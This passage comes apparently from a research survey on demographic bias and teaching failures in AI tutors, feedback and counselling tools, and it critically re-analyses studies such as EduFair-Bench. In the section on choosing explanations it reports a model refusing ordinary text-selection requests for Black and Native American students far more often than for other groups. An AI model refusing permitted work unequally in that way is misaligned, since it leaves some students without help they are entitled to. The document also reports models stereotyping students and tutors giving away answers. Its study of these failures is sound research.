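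Teachers can avoid much of the dispute by describing what a student needs instead of the student's group. In *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026), Texas teacher Katrina Sacurom explains that she leaves out personal context and gives her writing tool a goal, such as moving a student from one to three sentences per answer to four or five. This works only if the tool does not automatically add labels from the school's records.

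Researchers could separate useful adaptation from stereotyping by extending the same audit. They would submit essays with many grammar errors and essays with almost none, each with and without the ELL label. If the label led to better explanations of real errors, the model would be adapting to a need. If it also produced grammar comments on the nearly faultless essays, or displaced comments on weak arguments, the model would be relying on a stereotype. Teachers who did not know whether the model had received the label could judge whether each comment was correct and worth making. Researchers could also replace the label with a specific need, such as "often leaves out articles", to check whether the label adds anything useful.

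The strongest evidence would come from students. A school could randomly give ELLs either feedback tailored to their designation or feedback the model writes without that information, then compare their revisions and their next unaided essays. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 students in each group. Including other students would show whether the tailored feedback helps ELLs in particular or is better or worse for everyone. Diversifying Econ's *Wise feedback* describes randomized field experiments by Yeager and colleagues (2014) that measured similar outcomes. Feedback that combined high standards with reassurance made minority adolescents more likely to revise an essay and improved their final drafts.

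## Tutoring conversations

A grading or feedback tool usually replies once, but a tutor replies many times, and each reply changes what the student writes next. Suppose Ana and Ben make the same mistake about sand dunes. The tutor asks Ana which force pulls the grains down, but tells Ben that it is gravity. Ana guesses wrong and gets another hint, while Ben writes "ok" and stops. Their conversations soon differ so much that an auditor can't compare them line by line.

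Counting the same behavior in both conversations doesn't fully solve this. An auditor can measure how often a tutor notices mistakes only from student turns that contain them, and the tutor's earlier hints affect how many there are. Ben made only one mistake, so there is less evidence of how often the tutor notices his mistakes than Ana's.

Good tutoring has several goals, which can conflict. A question that leads a student to the next step may give away half the answer, and a kind correction may leave the student with nothing to do. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) found that language models' measured success at math tutoring depended on the evaluation criteria. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) scored both the chatbot's guidance and the student's response to it in 9,490 chats, and found a mismatch between tutoring benchmarks and real use.

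### How EduFair-Bench audits a conversation

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) extends the matched-input audit to whole conversations. Its question bank has 907 mathematics problems and 500 questions each in physics and chemistry. The mathematics problems came with sample tutoring dialogues, and the researchers kept only those whose dialogue had at least four exchanges and two student errors, so that there would be something to teach.

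In the next stage, a tutor model discusses each question with a *simulated student*, a language model instructed to play a learner. The student is always Llama 3.1 8B, playing an unmotivated teenager who makes mistakes and asks for the answer. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that simulated students of this kind imitate real ones poorly. The tutor is told to guide the student without giving the answer away. It also receives one sentence about the student, such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class."

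The nine labels cover gender (female or male), origin (native-born or immigrant), first language (English or another) and family income (low-income, middle-class or high-income). In the main experiment, only the tutor receives the label, so a systematic difference between two conversations on the same question must start with the tutor. Each conversation ends when the tutor states or confirms the answer, or after ten turns.

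A *model judge*, a language model that rates another model's output, then scores every tutor turn on five measures:

- *Mistake recognition*: the tutor responds to the specific error in the student's last turn.
- *Answer leakage*: the tutor reveals an answer or a key step that the student should have worked out. (This is a fault with any student, but the audit looks only for differences between groups.)
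- *Scaffolding*: the tutor asks a concrete question about a necessary next step and doesn't answer it in the same turn.
- *Actionability*: the turn leaves the student with a specific task that takes some thought.
- *Corrective tone*: the tutor softens a correction ("not quite") instead of making it bluntly ("wrong").

A conversation's score on each measure is the share of tutor turns that show the behavior. For recognition and tone, only turns that follow a student mistake count.

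Three education researchers labeled 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations to check the judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the researchers was 0.79 for both scaffolding and actionability, 0.87 for leakage, 0.94 for recognition and 1.00 for tone. Agreement may be lower on new conversations, because the researchers had refined their rubric on these 18.

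The judge sometimes gave the tutor credit for asking a question that the tutor then answered itself. Zhao and colleagues argue that this error affects both groups alike, so it can't create a gap between them. Their argument holds only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often for both groups, and the audit is meant to detect differences of that sort.

The last stage is a paired test. For each question, the researchers subtract the score with one label from the score with the other. They rank the differences by size, ignoring direction, and add up the ranks that favor each group. If W₊ and W₋ are the two sums, the *rank-biserial correlation* is

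r = (W₊ − W₋) ÷ (W₊ + W₋).

Suppose five questions give differences of +0.5, +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1. Their ranks by absolute size are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so W₊ is 11, W₋ is 4, and r is (11 − 4) ÷ 15 = 0.47. The share of the rank total that favors the group with the positive differences is (1 + r) ÷ 2, or 73% here. An r of 0 means an even split, and 1 or −1 means that every difference favors the same group.

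The largest average r in the main results is 0.281, which corresponds to about 64% of the ranked difference favoring one group and 36% the other. This doesn't mean that 64% of students get better tutoring, because questions with equal scores don't count toward either sum. It also doesn't measure how large the differences are, since r would be 1 if a tutor recognized mistakes even slightly more often for one group on every question.

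### Results for five tutors

The five tutors are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL 7B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 mini. None is among today's leading models or is a school product like LiveHint AI, a commercial tutor that other researchers have audited. The table shows |r|, the absolute value of r, averaged over the five measures and three subjects. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 as the smallest gap that matters in practice.

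| Tutor | Gender | Family income | First language | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| TutorRL 7B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| All five | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that first language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender or income. The three largest averages for a single subject fit this conclusion, and all are in physics: 0.281 for DeepSeek on first language, 0.216 for DeepSeek on immigration, and 0.206 for GPT-5 mini on first language. Across all the results, however, the immigration gap is no further from zero than the income gap. The conclusion also depends heavily on DeepSeek. Without it, first language and income tie at 0.11, gender is at 0.10 and immigration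 is lowest at 0.08.

The study also concludes that capability and fairness are largely unrelated. Llama, which the researchers consider the weakest tutor, has the smallest gaps, and the other four show no clear order. But the study measures only the gaps between groups and doesn't report how well each tutor taught. A tutor can have small gaps because it teaches everyone equally badly, just as the models that gave both mathematics worksheets 100 showed no gap between them.

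TutorRL is Qwen2.5 7B trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and the training process rewards those that teach well. Comparing the two models shows how this training affected bias. Gaps in tone shrank from 0.29 to 0.16 in physics and from 0.16 to 0.10 in chemistry. Gaps in mistake recognition grew in mathematics (0.10 to 0.17) and physics (0.15 to 0.21) but shrank in chemistry (0.24 to 0.13).

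The change is clearer by group. First-language gaps grew in all three subjects, while the averages for gender, income and immigration fell. Zhao and colleagues describe this as redistributing bias instead of removing it, though the overall average fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10. One pair of models isn't enough to show whether training for teaching skill usually changes bias in this way.

### Names and mismatched genders

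In another experiment, the tutor received only the student's name, which was Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. The gaps averaged 0.14 in physics and about 0.07 in the other two subjects. Llama had small gaps with explicit labels, but its physics gap reached 0.205 when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity. In the Stanford study of written feedback, names mostly had weaker effects than labels. The tutoring experiment used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so an effect may be specific to the name "Wei" and not apply to Asian boys in general.

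The researchers also told both sides of the conversation a gender, and sometimes told them different ones. When the genders differed, the gap between genders was larger in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. Qwen's gap in mathematics rose from 0.07 to 0.24, and GPT-5 mini's in physics from 0.17 to 0.29. Zhao and colleagues conclude that contradictory information amplifies the gaps, and that the tutor's handling of gender is a major source of bias.

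A simpler possible explanation is that two separate effects add together. Let t be the effect of telling the tutor that the student is female, and s the effect of telling the simulated student that it is female. The matched gap is then s + t. The mismatched gap is s − t, because it compares a student told it is female, whose tutor is told the student is male, with the reverse. If s = 0.15 and t = −0.05, for example, the matched gap is 0.10 and the mismatched gap is 0.20. Neither effect amplifies the other, and most of the gap comes from the simulated student.

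A better comparison would keep the student's stated gender the same and change only what the tutor is told. The experiment already includes the conversations for this, so it would need only a new analysis.

### How much of the gap is noise

Averaging absolute values has two drawbacks. It hides which group is worse off, and it gives a positive number even when the labels have no effect. In that case r would vary around zero with a standard deviation of

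SD(r) = √[2(2n + 1) ÷ (3n(n + 1))],

where n is the number of questions on which the two labels' scores differ. With n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.115 and the average |r| is about 0.8 × 0.115 = 0.09, just short of the 0.10 threshold. Averaging over five measures doesn't bring this down, because absolute values can't cancel out.

If the measures were independent, nearly two in five such averages would exceed 0.10 by chance. In the main results, 25 of 60 did. The match may be a coincidence, since Zhao and colleagues do not report how many pairs were untied. With 400 untied pairs, noise would produce an average of only about 0.05. But there were probably many ties, because a tutor that softens every correction gets the same tone score with both labels.

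Noise also makes some comparisons between tutors or between subjects unfair. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-5 mini on 30% of the questions, so its noise is about 1.8 times that of the other tutors if ties are equally common. Recognition and tone had many of the largest gaps in physics and chemistry, but they count only when the student has made a mistake, so they may depend on fewer pairs.

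DeepSeek's average of 0.281 in physics is too large to be noise if there were around 100 untied pairs. Almost half of it comes from mistake recognition, where r is −0.63. That r would be more than five standard deviations from zero with 100 untied pairs, but only about 2.5 with 20. Among 300 results from 20 pairs each, chance alone would produce about four that large.

The study's appendix gives r with its sign, which shows how much the averages conceal. These are some of the results for first language:

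| Tutor and subject | Leakage | Scaffolding | Actionability | Tone | Recognition | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, physics | −0.14 | +0.23 | +0.24 | −0.16 | −0.63 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek, chemistry | +0.08 | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 mini, physics | −0.17 | +0.22 | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| TutorRL, mathematics | −0.03 | +0.17 | +0.21 | +0.06 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
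| TutorRL, physics | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.20 | +0.40 | 0.14 |

No group does consistently worse. In physics, DeepSeek gave one group more scaffolding and the other more recognition of mistakes, but in chemistry the second group got more scaffolding. TutorRL's gap in recognizing mistakes favors one group in mathematics and the other in physics. A real bias can depend on the subject, but random variation would also produce reversals like these.

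Zhao and colleagues do not state which group a positive value favors. If they subtracted in the order they list the labels, positive values favor native English speakers on every measure except leakage. DeepSeek would then have recognized more of the mistakes made by physics students with another first language than of those made by native speakers. For income, they report one value per measure in the appendix without specifying which two of the three income levels they compared.

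The confidence intervals in the appendix don't show which gaps are real. The study describes them as bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating r on many random resamples of the questions. Such intervals should be narrower for 907 questions than for 150. But each published interval extends 0.10 + 0.4 × |r| on either side of the estimate, to within rounding and up to a maximum of 0.28, however many questions the tutor had.

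As a result, only results with |r| of 0.17 or more count as significant. By that standard, 56 of the 300 results are significant, compared with the 15 expected by chance if the intervals were sound. But resampling would not produce such a regular pattern, so the intervals need to be recalculated from the conversations before anyone relies on that count.

The audit also lacks a baseline from repeated conversations with the same label, like the one Du and colleagues got for written feedback. Without one, the evidence that some of these tutors respond to labels is only suggestive. It is strongest for DeepSeek in physics, and it doesn't establish which students are disadvantaged.

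### Students who write in dialect or another language

In EduFair-Bench, a student "whose first language is a language other than English" writes the same kind of English as the other simulated students, because the simulated student isn't given the label. The audit therefore tests how tutors respond to a description of a language learner rather than to a learner's English, which real tutoring products are more likely to encounter.

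Dialect can reduce the accuracy of a model's answers. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted multiple-choice questions into other varieties of English and found lower accuracy on average. One of the question sets was SciQ, the source of EduFair-Bench's physics and chemistry questions. Among questions that models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in African American and Singaporean English fell by 7 to 20 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

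These drops probably overstate the effect of dialect, because when researchers keep only the questions a model got right, rewording can lower the score but not raise it. Rewording the same questions in standard English would show how much of the drop comes from dialect. Still, accuracy was also lower when the researchers counted all the questions, and a tutor that misunderstands a question is unlikely to give useful hints about it.

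Models also tend to move away from a user's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models real tweets in African American English and compared dialect and standard continuations, such as "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". All six preferred the standard version, and grammatical features of the dialect triggered this preference more strongly than other features. Changing the models' internal activity shifted the preference more than instructions did.

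*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) followed ten families of open models through the stages of their training. The models' replies converged on standard English whatever variety the user wrote in. Training on people's preferences between replies favored matching a user's British spelling over matching stigmatized dialects. Training on replies in the user's dialect worked only with large numbers of examples, and it also made the models use dialect with people who wrote in standard English.

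A tutor can reasonably reply in standard English, since many students expect it and imitating their dialect could be condescending. It would do harm if it treated "they be similar" as a mistake in a geometry lesson, or asked the student who wrote it fewer demanding questions. Neither study tested tutoring, so they don't show whether this happens. An auditor could find out by giving a tutor the same student messages in dialect and in standard English and scoring its replies on EduFair-Bench's five measures.

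For students who use another language altogether, researchers usually test whether the tutor works in that language. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) tested five models on tutoring and three other educational tasks, using 91,000 outputs. The models did worse in languages with less training text, though some still performed well. *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that developers have built many AI tutors mainly in English, and that researchers have done very little testing of mathematical reasoning in Sinhala or Tamil.

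*Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) describes a computing tutor that answers in English and Mandarin and adds a glossary of technical terms. It adequately answered 76 of 91 student posts, including 89% of those about programming but only 62% of those about course logistics. Without the same test on native speakers' posts, these figures don't show whether the tutor serves both groups equally well.

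Tutors of bilingual students also need to tell mathematical errors from language problems. A student who doesn't know the word "denominator" needs a translation, not another lesson on fractions. *Separating Math Errors from Language Barriers* (2026) combined fixed rules about language with a language model and classified 73 of 74 answers correctly. The answers came from Spanish-English bilingual students in US schools that receive federal funds for low-income pupils. With so few answers, the true accuracy could be as low as about 93%. Similar small models differed in accuracy when given identical instructions, so a school can't assume that a different model would do as well.

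### Stereotypes in language practice

A tutor can also fail a student by letting a stereotype pass without comment. In *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*, Arronte Alvarez and Fincham (2026) started with real conversations between an AI tutor and learners of English at a Southeast Asian university. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrite each conversation to include one new turn based on a public collection of stereotypes, while keeping the learner's level and typical errors. Two experts then removed faulty cases, leaving 1,727 conversations. The inserted turn was a stereotype in 610 of them, contradicted one in 554, and was neutral in 563.

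Three models then had to say which kind each conversation contained.

| Model | Accuracy in tutoring conversations | Accuracy on the original collection | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 51% | 94% |

A model that always answered "stereotype" would have been right 35% of the time. The models changed their answers in only 0.1% of cases when asked to reconsider. Claude had the lowest score for confident errors, but when it made a wrong judgment, its feedback to the student was usually as confident as the judgment.

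The low accuracy is less alarming than it looks because Claude did worst on turns that contradicted a stereotype, and missing those does a student little harm. It recognized only 18% of them, compared with 56% of the stereotypes and 90% of the neutral turns. The 44% of stereotypes that Claude missed matter more, although spotting a stereotype on request is different from responding well to one during a lesson. The test also doesn't compare groups of students, so it measures a tutor's judgment about social bias, not whether the tutor treats learners unequally.

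### Comparing replies and learning

Auditors could avoid much of the difficulty with branching conversations by cutting off a real transcript when a student makes a mistake, changing only the label or the dialect, and comparing the tutor's next reply. Every reply would then follow the same history. *TutorMoments-Preview* provides 462 suitable tutoring transcripts, in which teachers marked more than 1,500 key moments. This method would miss effects that build up over a conversation, so auditors would still need full simulations.

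Neither method measures learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI tutors and found that studies often evaluate teaching behavior but much less often measure what people learn, especially whether they retain it. A gap in scaffolding might not affect learning, or the effects of a small gap might add up over a year.

Large experiments on learning are feasible. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) measured the gains of 2,383 people practicing for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and expert human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains. Comparing gains between groups of students would take even more people. If all 2,383 had used the same AI tutor and half had belonged to each group, the study would have had 80% power only to detect differences in gains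 of about 0.11 standard deviations or more.

Even if a tutor helps all groups of students equally, students from poorer families may have to use a worse tutor. A matched-input audit can't detect this gap, but *FairTutor* (2026) addresses it by comparing premium and budget AI tutors instead of groups of students. Its test has only 50 questions, with one reply to each.

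## Choosing explanations and advising students

Grades and comments are based on work that a student has already done. To choose a text, write an explanation or recommend a course, a model has to estimate what the student can manage, often from very little information. An estimate that is too low is hard to notice, because the student never sees the harder text or hears about the more ambitious course.

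### One label and a choice of levels

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, had nine models match explanations to students. All nine models are now old. The researchers assembled over 17,000 explanations, with three or five levels of difficulty for each subject. The prompt gave the model one label, such as "a low-income student", and told it to choose "based on your estimation of their abilities and experience with the topic". The 27 labels covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income.

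In a separate task, models wrote their own explanations of 207 subjects. The researchers estimated each text's US grade level with three readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length.

Let F be the average level that a model gives to students with one label. The researchers compare it with the other labels in the same category, such as income:

Z = (F − mean of F in the category) ÷ standard deviation in the category.

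Two measures summarize the category. *Mean Absolute Bias* (MAB) is the typical distance from the category's mean, and *Maximum Difference Bias* (MDB) is the distance between the two extremes:

MAB = average of |Z| over all labels in the category

MDB = highest Z − lowest Z.

Suppose a model picks an average level of 2.4 for low-income students, 3.0 for middle-income students and 3.6 for high-income students, and its individual choices have a standard deviation of 1.2. The Z values for the three groups are then −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so MAB is 0.33 and MDB is 1.0.

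The published formula, however, appears to use the standard deviation of the three averages, which is only 0.49. That makes MAB 0.82 and MDB 2.45. Averages of 2.94, 3.00 and 3.06 would produce the same values, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gaps between them. If the researchers calculated it this way, neither measure shows how large a bias is, and ranking the categories by either one means little.

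### Income, disability and reversed stereotypes

MAB was highest for income, and MDB was highest for income and disability. Both were lowest for sex and race.

The audit also included the labels "beginner", "average" and "expert" for reference. In nearly every test, the differences between income levels resembled the differences between these labels, so the models apparently used family income as a stand-in for knowledge. The instructions encouraged this, since they asked for an estimate of ability and supplied nothing else to base it on. "Disabled" may likewise suggest a limit on what a student can do, although using a wheelchair does not mean a student needs simpler explanations. Weissburg and colleagues did not test either interpretation.

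The explanations differed in content as well as level. When GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student, it used the example of trading apples for oranges. For a high-income student, it assumed the student might be involved in international business.

A *reversed stereotype* is a difference in the opposite direction from the familiar prejudice. GPT-4o chose harder news articles but wrote simpler explanations for physically disabled and neurodivergent students than for able-bodied and neurotypical students. The choice of harder articles is a reversed stereotype, and it can still do harm because students learn as little from a text that is too hard as from one that is too easy.

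When choosing texts, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed reversed stereotypes in every category. But when writing texts, both models, like GPT-4o, followed the usual stereotypes about disability, income and national origin. A school therefore can't assume that a model that chooses texts fairly will also write them fairly.

Llama also refused to choose any text for over 90% of requests about Black and Native American students, but for under 20% of requests about every other group. Weissburg and colleagues left these refusals out of the bias scores. In a product, such refusals would leave some students with no explanation.

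### Caste, college and income together

Real students belong to several groups at once. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to fuller descriptions of university students. Indian profiles combined caste, income, gender, disability, location, school board, type of college and language of instruction. American profiles replaced caste with race and included the type of school. Four models, none of them current, chose or wrote explanations for 100 profiles from each country. Some of the problems being explained came from the Joint Entrance Examination, which selects students for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's elite engineering colleges.

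All four models gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income students, with significant gaps of 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. Students at prestigious colleges also tended to get more complex explanations. Caste and race made little consistent difference by themselves. Disability lowered the complexity of explanations from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised it slightly with gpt-oss-20b, another reversed stereotype.

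Gupta and colleagues say that the language of instruction had the largest single effect in India, but their detailed results don't support this. Language had a significant effect in only two of the four models, and the effect was at most 0.41 standard deviations, about half the largest effect of income. They also report that the most complex tenth of explanations all went to students taught in English, but their list of the most complex explanations includes several for students taught in Hindi or a regional language.

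The study's main claim is that disadvantages do more harm in combination than their separate effects would suggest. The gap between the most privileged and the most marginalized profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. The claim about combined harm can be checked against the table, which shows the average grade level of GPT-4o mini's explanations of entrance-exam problems to students with Indian profiles.

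| Family income | No disability | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.33 | 10.70 |
| Middle | 11.20 | 10.40 |
| Low | 10.65 | 9.87 |

Low income alone lowers the level by 0.68 grades (11.33 − 10.65), and disability alone lowers it by 0.63. Together they lower it by 1.46, compared with 1.31 for the sum of the separate effects. The difference of 0.15 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17, so it could easily be chance. For college and income, the combined drop (1.15) is slightly less than the sum of the separate drops (1.30).

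These penalties therefore seem to add up rather than multiply. The combined audit is still useful, because separate audits of income and disability would each show a gap of about 0.7 grades but not that some students lose twice that.

Combining attributes also showed that strong evidence of ability did not cancel the effect of income. GPT-4o mini's explanations averaged 10.34 for low-income students at an IIT and 10.88 for high-income students at a state government college. The problems came from the exam that IIT students have to pass, so the model simplified its explanations for students who had already shown they could solve such problems.

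Examining attributes in combination can also reveal differences that averages for a single attribute hide. Students from the Scheduled Tribes, an official category of disadvantaged communities, received the same average level as students from the General category, 10.65. But the Scheduled Tribe average was 0.16 grades higher than the General average among students without a disability and 0.16 grades lower among students with one. This pattern could be due to chance, but an audit of caste alone could not detect patterns of this kind.

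The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of many of these results, because they treat thousands of explanations as independent when the explanations come from only 100 profiles per country. The American profiles are also unbalanced, with 83 rural students and eight urban ones, so it is hard to separate the attributes' effects.

A higher grade level doesn't mean a better explanation. In one example, Qwen 2.5 32B explained a circuit problem at grade 18.7 to a high-income IIT student and at grade 8.4 to a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. Both explanations wrongly find the voltage across a capacitor by subtracting 100 volts from 200. Because the circuit uses alternating current, the correct figure is about 173 volts.

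### Vague descriptions and concrete records

School counselors consider students' grades and attendance as well as their background. To find out how much such evidence matters, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues wrote 900 short descriptions of American school students for *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026). Some included almost nothing except that the student was being considered for a college recommendation. Others used vague praise or criticism, such as "hardworking" or "sometimes disengaged". The rest gave a grade average, an attendance rate and a disciplinary record.

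Each description appeared with 14 demographic labels and once with only "a student". Six models answered three multiple-choice questions about each version, which produced 243,000 answers on scales from 1 to 4. The bias for a label is the average answer for that label minus the average for "a student".

The average bias, ignoring direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete records. Income and class had the most consistent effects. When models were given only a label, their expectations for life after graduation were 0.59 points lower for low-income students than for "a student" and 0.39 points higher for affluent students, a gap of almost one point on a scale that spans three points.

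The result makes sense if a model behaves like someone who combines a student's record with an expectation about the student's group:

estimate = w × record + (1 − w) × group expectation.

The weight w is near 0 when the record contains almost no useful information and approaches 1 as the record becomes more informative. If expectations for two groups differ by one point, the estimates differ by a full point when w is 0 and by a quarter of a point when w is 0.75. For labels of income and class, the average bias fell from 0.31 with no other information to 0.08 with an average student's record, as if w had risen to about 0.74. This formula describes the models' behavior and is not evidence of how they work internally.

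Some results don't fit this pattern. When a description was vague and negative, models rated nearly every labeled group higher than "a student", as though any label were a reason for leniency. Black boys, for example, scored 0.56 points higher on suitability for gifted programs. In another case, concrete evidence reversed a bias instead of shrinking it. Models blamed lack of effort more for immigrant students than for other students when the description was vaguely positive (−0.25), but responded more sympathetically to immigrant students when it included average grades and attendance (+0.30).

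The test's format may also have exaggerated the improvement. If a record makes one of four options clearly correct, a model will choose it for everyone, which hides any small remaining bias. A scale from 1 to 100 would be more sensitive. But part of the remaining 0.07 may be noise, as with the averages in EduFair-Bench.

Bias also varied considerably between models. GPT-5.2 had the least, with a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 labels. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest differences by social class. Even when given average grades and attendance, DeepSeek Reasoner rated labeled students 0.29 points higher on average than "a student", so better information does not help with every model.

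### What to remove before asking a model

Teachers who remove personal information before using a model protect students' privacy and also remove the labels, such as race, that caused the differences in these audits. But personal information can also include grades, and deleting those increases bias because the model then depends more on the remaining cues, such as dialect or the name of a school.

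The counseling results therefore support describing a student's needs rather than the student's group, as the Texas teacher Katrina Sacurom does with her writing tool. A note such as "solves linear equations but makes sign errors with negative numbers" reveals much less about the student than a full school record and is more useful for choosing an exercise.

*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested whether good evidence keeps names from biasing team assignments. Three models divided invented classes of 28 students into four software teams, and names were the only cue to gender and nationality. Each model made 11,200 assignments.

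Given only students' names, all three models tended to assign men to core development, which builds the main program, and women to interface design. With GPT-4.1, men's odds of being assigned to core development rather than interface design were about eight times women's. When the models were also given detailed skills that suited both teams equally, men's odds were still 2.5 times women's with GPT-4.1, 1.4 times with DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.8 times with GPT-5.2. If a woman with such skills had a 50% chance of being assigned to core development, a man with the same skills would have a 59% chance with DeepSeek and 74% with GPT-5.2.

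Evidence of skill therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it, and Entezami and colleagues advise instructors to leave out unnecessary cues such as names. An instructor would have trouble noticing the bias, because over 99% of the assignments matched the student's skills. It affects which of two suitable teams a student joins, so it is visible only across many students.

GPT-5.2 was the least biased model in the counseling study, but it had the largest gender gap in this choice between teams. A school that picks a model for its good results on one task may get poor results on another.

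### Stereotypes in the material itself

Teaching material can carry a stereotype even if every student receives the same material. In Stanford HAI's interview *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024), Faye-Marie Vassel describes a test in which older models wrote stories about a star student and a struggling one. The struggling student usually had a name that suggested a minority group, and in some settings the imbalance was about a thousandfold. Characters named Maria were almost never the star, and characters named Sarah often helped those named Jamal and Carlos.

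Generated pictures can have a similar problem. Entezami and colleagues generated 500 images for software engineering lectures, with prompts such as "a software engineer debugging a project". When an image showed one person, that person was a man in 93% of the images from GPT Image 2 and 76% of those from Imagen 4. Most of the people were also light-skinned. Images of groups were more balanced.

Whether 76% counts as biased depends on the comparison. It is far from half, but close to the share of men among US bachelor's students in computer science, which is about 74% according to a survey the study cites. Imagen 4 roughly reproduced the existing imbalance, while GPT Image 2 exaggerated it. A lecturer who hopes to attract more women to the field would have reason to reject both models' images.

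For text, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, measured how strongly a lesson associates groups with particular traits. The test uses embeddings, as Du and colleagues did to compare feedback, but of single words in context. For a word such as "Chinese" and two sets of traits, A and B, it calculates

association = average similarity to A − average similarity to B.

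The difference between two groups' average associations, divided by the standard deviation, gives an effect size.

People normally have to choose the words for each set, which is slow and subjective. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o extract them instead, and compared the resulting scores with those from lists that three people had compiled. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.993, but the comparison covered only four AI-written lessons for training tutors, so the true correlation could be as low as about 0.70. The agreement shows only that GPT-4o can replace people in compiling the lists, not that the score identifies material that would harm students.

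A single score can miss stereotypes that are obvious to a reader. One lesson associated a Chinese student with discipline and precision, an American with independence and creativity, and a German with practical skills. For lessons with several groups, Peng and colleagues average the scores for all pairs, so a positive association in one pair can cancel a negative one in another. Reporting each pair separately would avoid this.

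## Wrong answers, answers given away and unsafe replies

Some failures can harm students of any group. An LLM tutor can teach something false, do a student's work for them, accept a mistake, or reply badly to an upset child. Researchers look for these failures by comparing each reply with what a good teacher would write, so the tests usually don't need to indicate the student's demographic group.

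### Right answers with wrong steps

Early tests showed that a model could solve a problem and still explain it badly. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) had evaluators play students and ask five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, for help with 30 college algebra problems. The models reached the right final answer in 88.6% of the 150 dialogues, but on average the two reviewers found only 56.6% of the dialogues entirely correct. In about a third of the dialogues, therefore, the model made a mistake but still finished with the right answer.

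A tutor is more likely to make a mistake the longer a conversation runs. If each reply has a 95% chance of being correct, a tutor that replies ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of making no mistake.

The reviewers also rated 90% of the dialogues as high-quality tutoring, though the bar was low, at 11 of 20 points. At least a third of the dialogues therefore met this standard despite being partly wrong. All five models are now old, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes in school algebra, so the 56.6% is not a reliable estimate for a current tutor.

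### Recognizing a student's mistake

A tutor can also mislead a student by accepting a wrong answer. The organizers of a 2025 contest on evaluating AI tutors collected tutors' replies to mathematics students who had made a mistake or were confused, and labeled each reply. *LexiLogic at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Bhattacharyya, Roy and colleagues, 2025) lists the labels for 250 replies by each of these tutors.

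| Tutor | Clearly recognizes the mistake | Makes the next step clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 46% |
| Gemini | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet | 85% | 56% |
| Phi-3 | 27% | 11% |
| Expert human tutors | 75% | 80% |

Most of these older models recognized mistakes more often than the human experts did. But another 19% of the experts' replies recognized the mistake "to some extent", perhaps because an experienced tutor often hints at an error without naming it. The experts were the best at leaving the student with something to do.

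These figures don't show whether a tutor gives in when a student insists. An auditor could test that by presenting each wrong answer twice, once hesitantly and once with "my teacher said this is right", and comparing how often the tutor accepts each version. The test would also need students who defend a correct answer, because otherwise a tutor that contradicts everybody would pass.

### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

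The best-known evidence that giving away answers does harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

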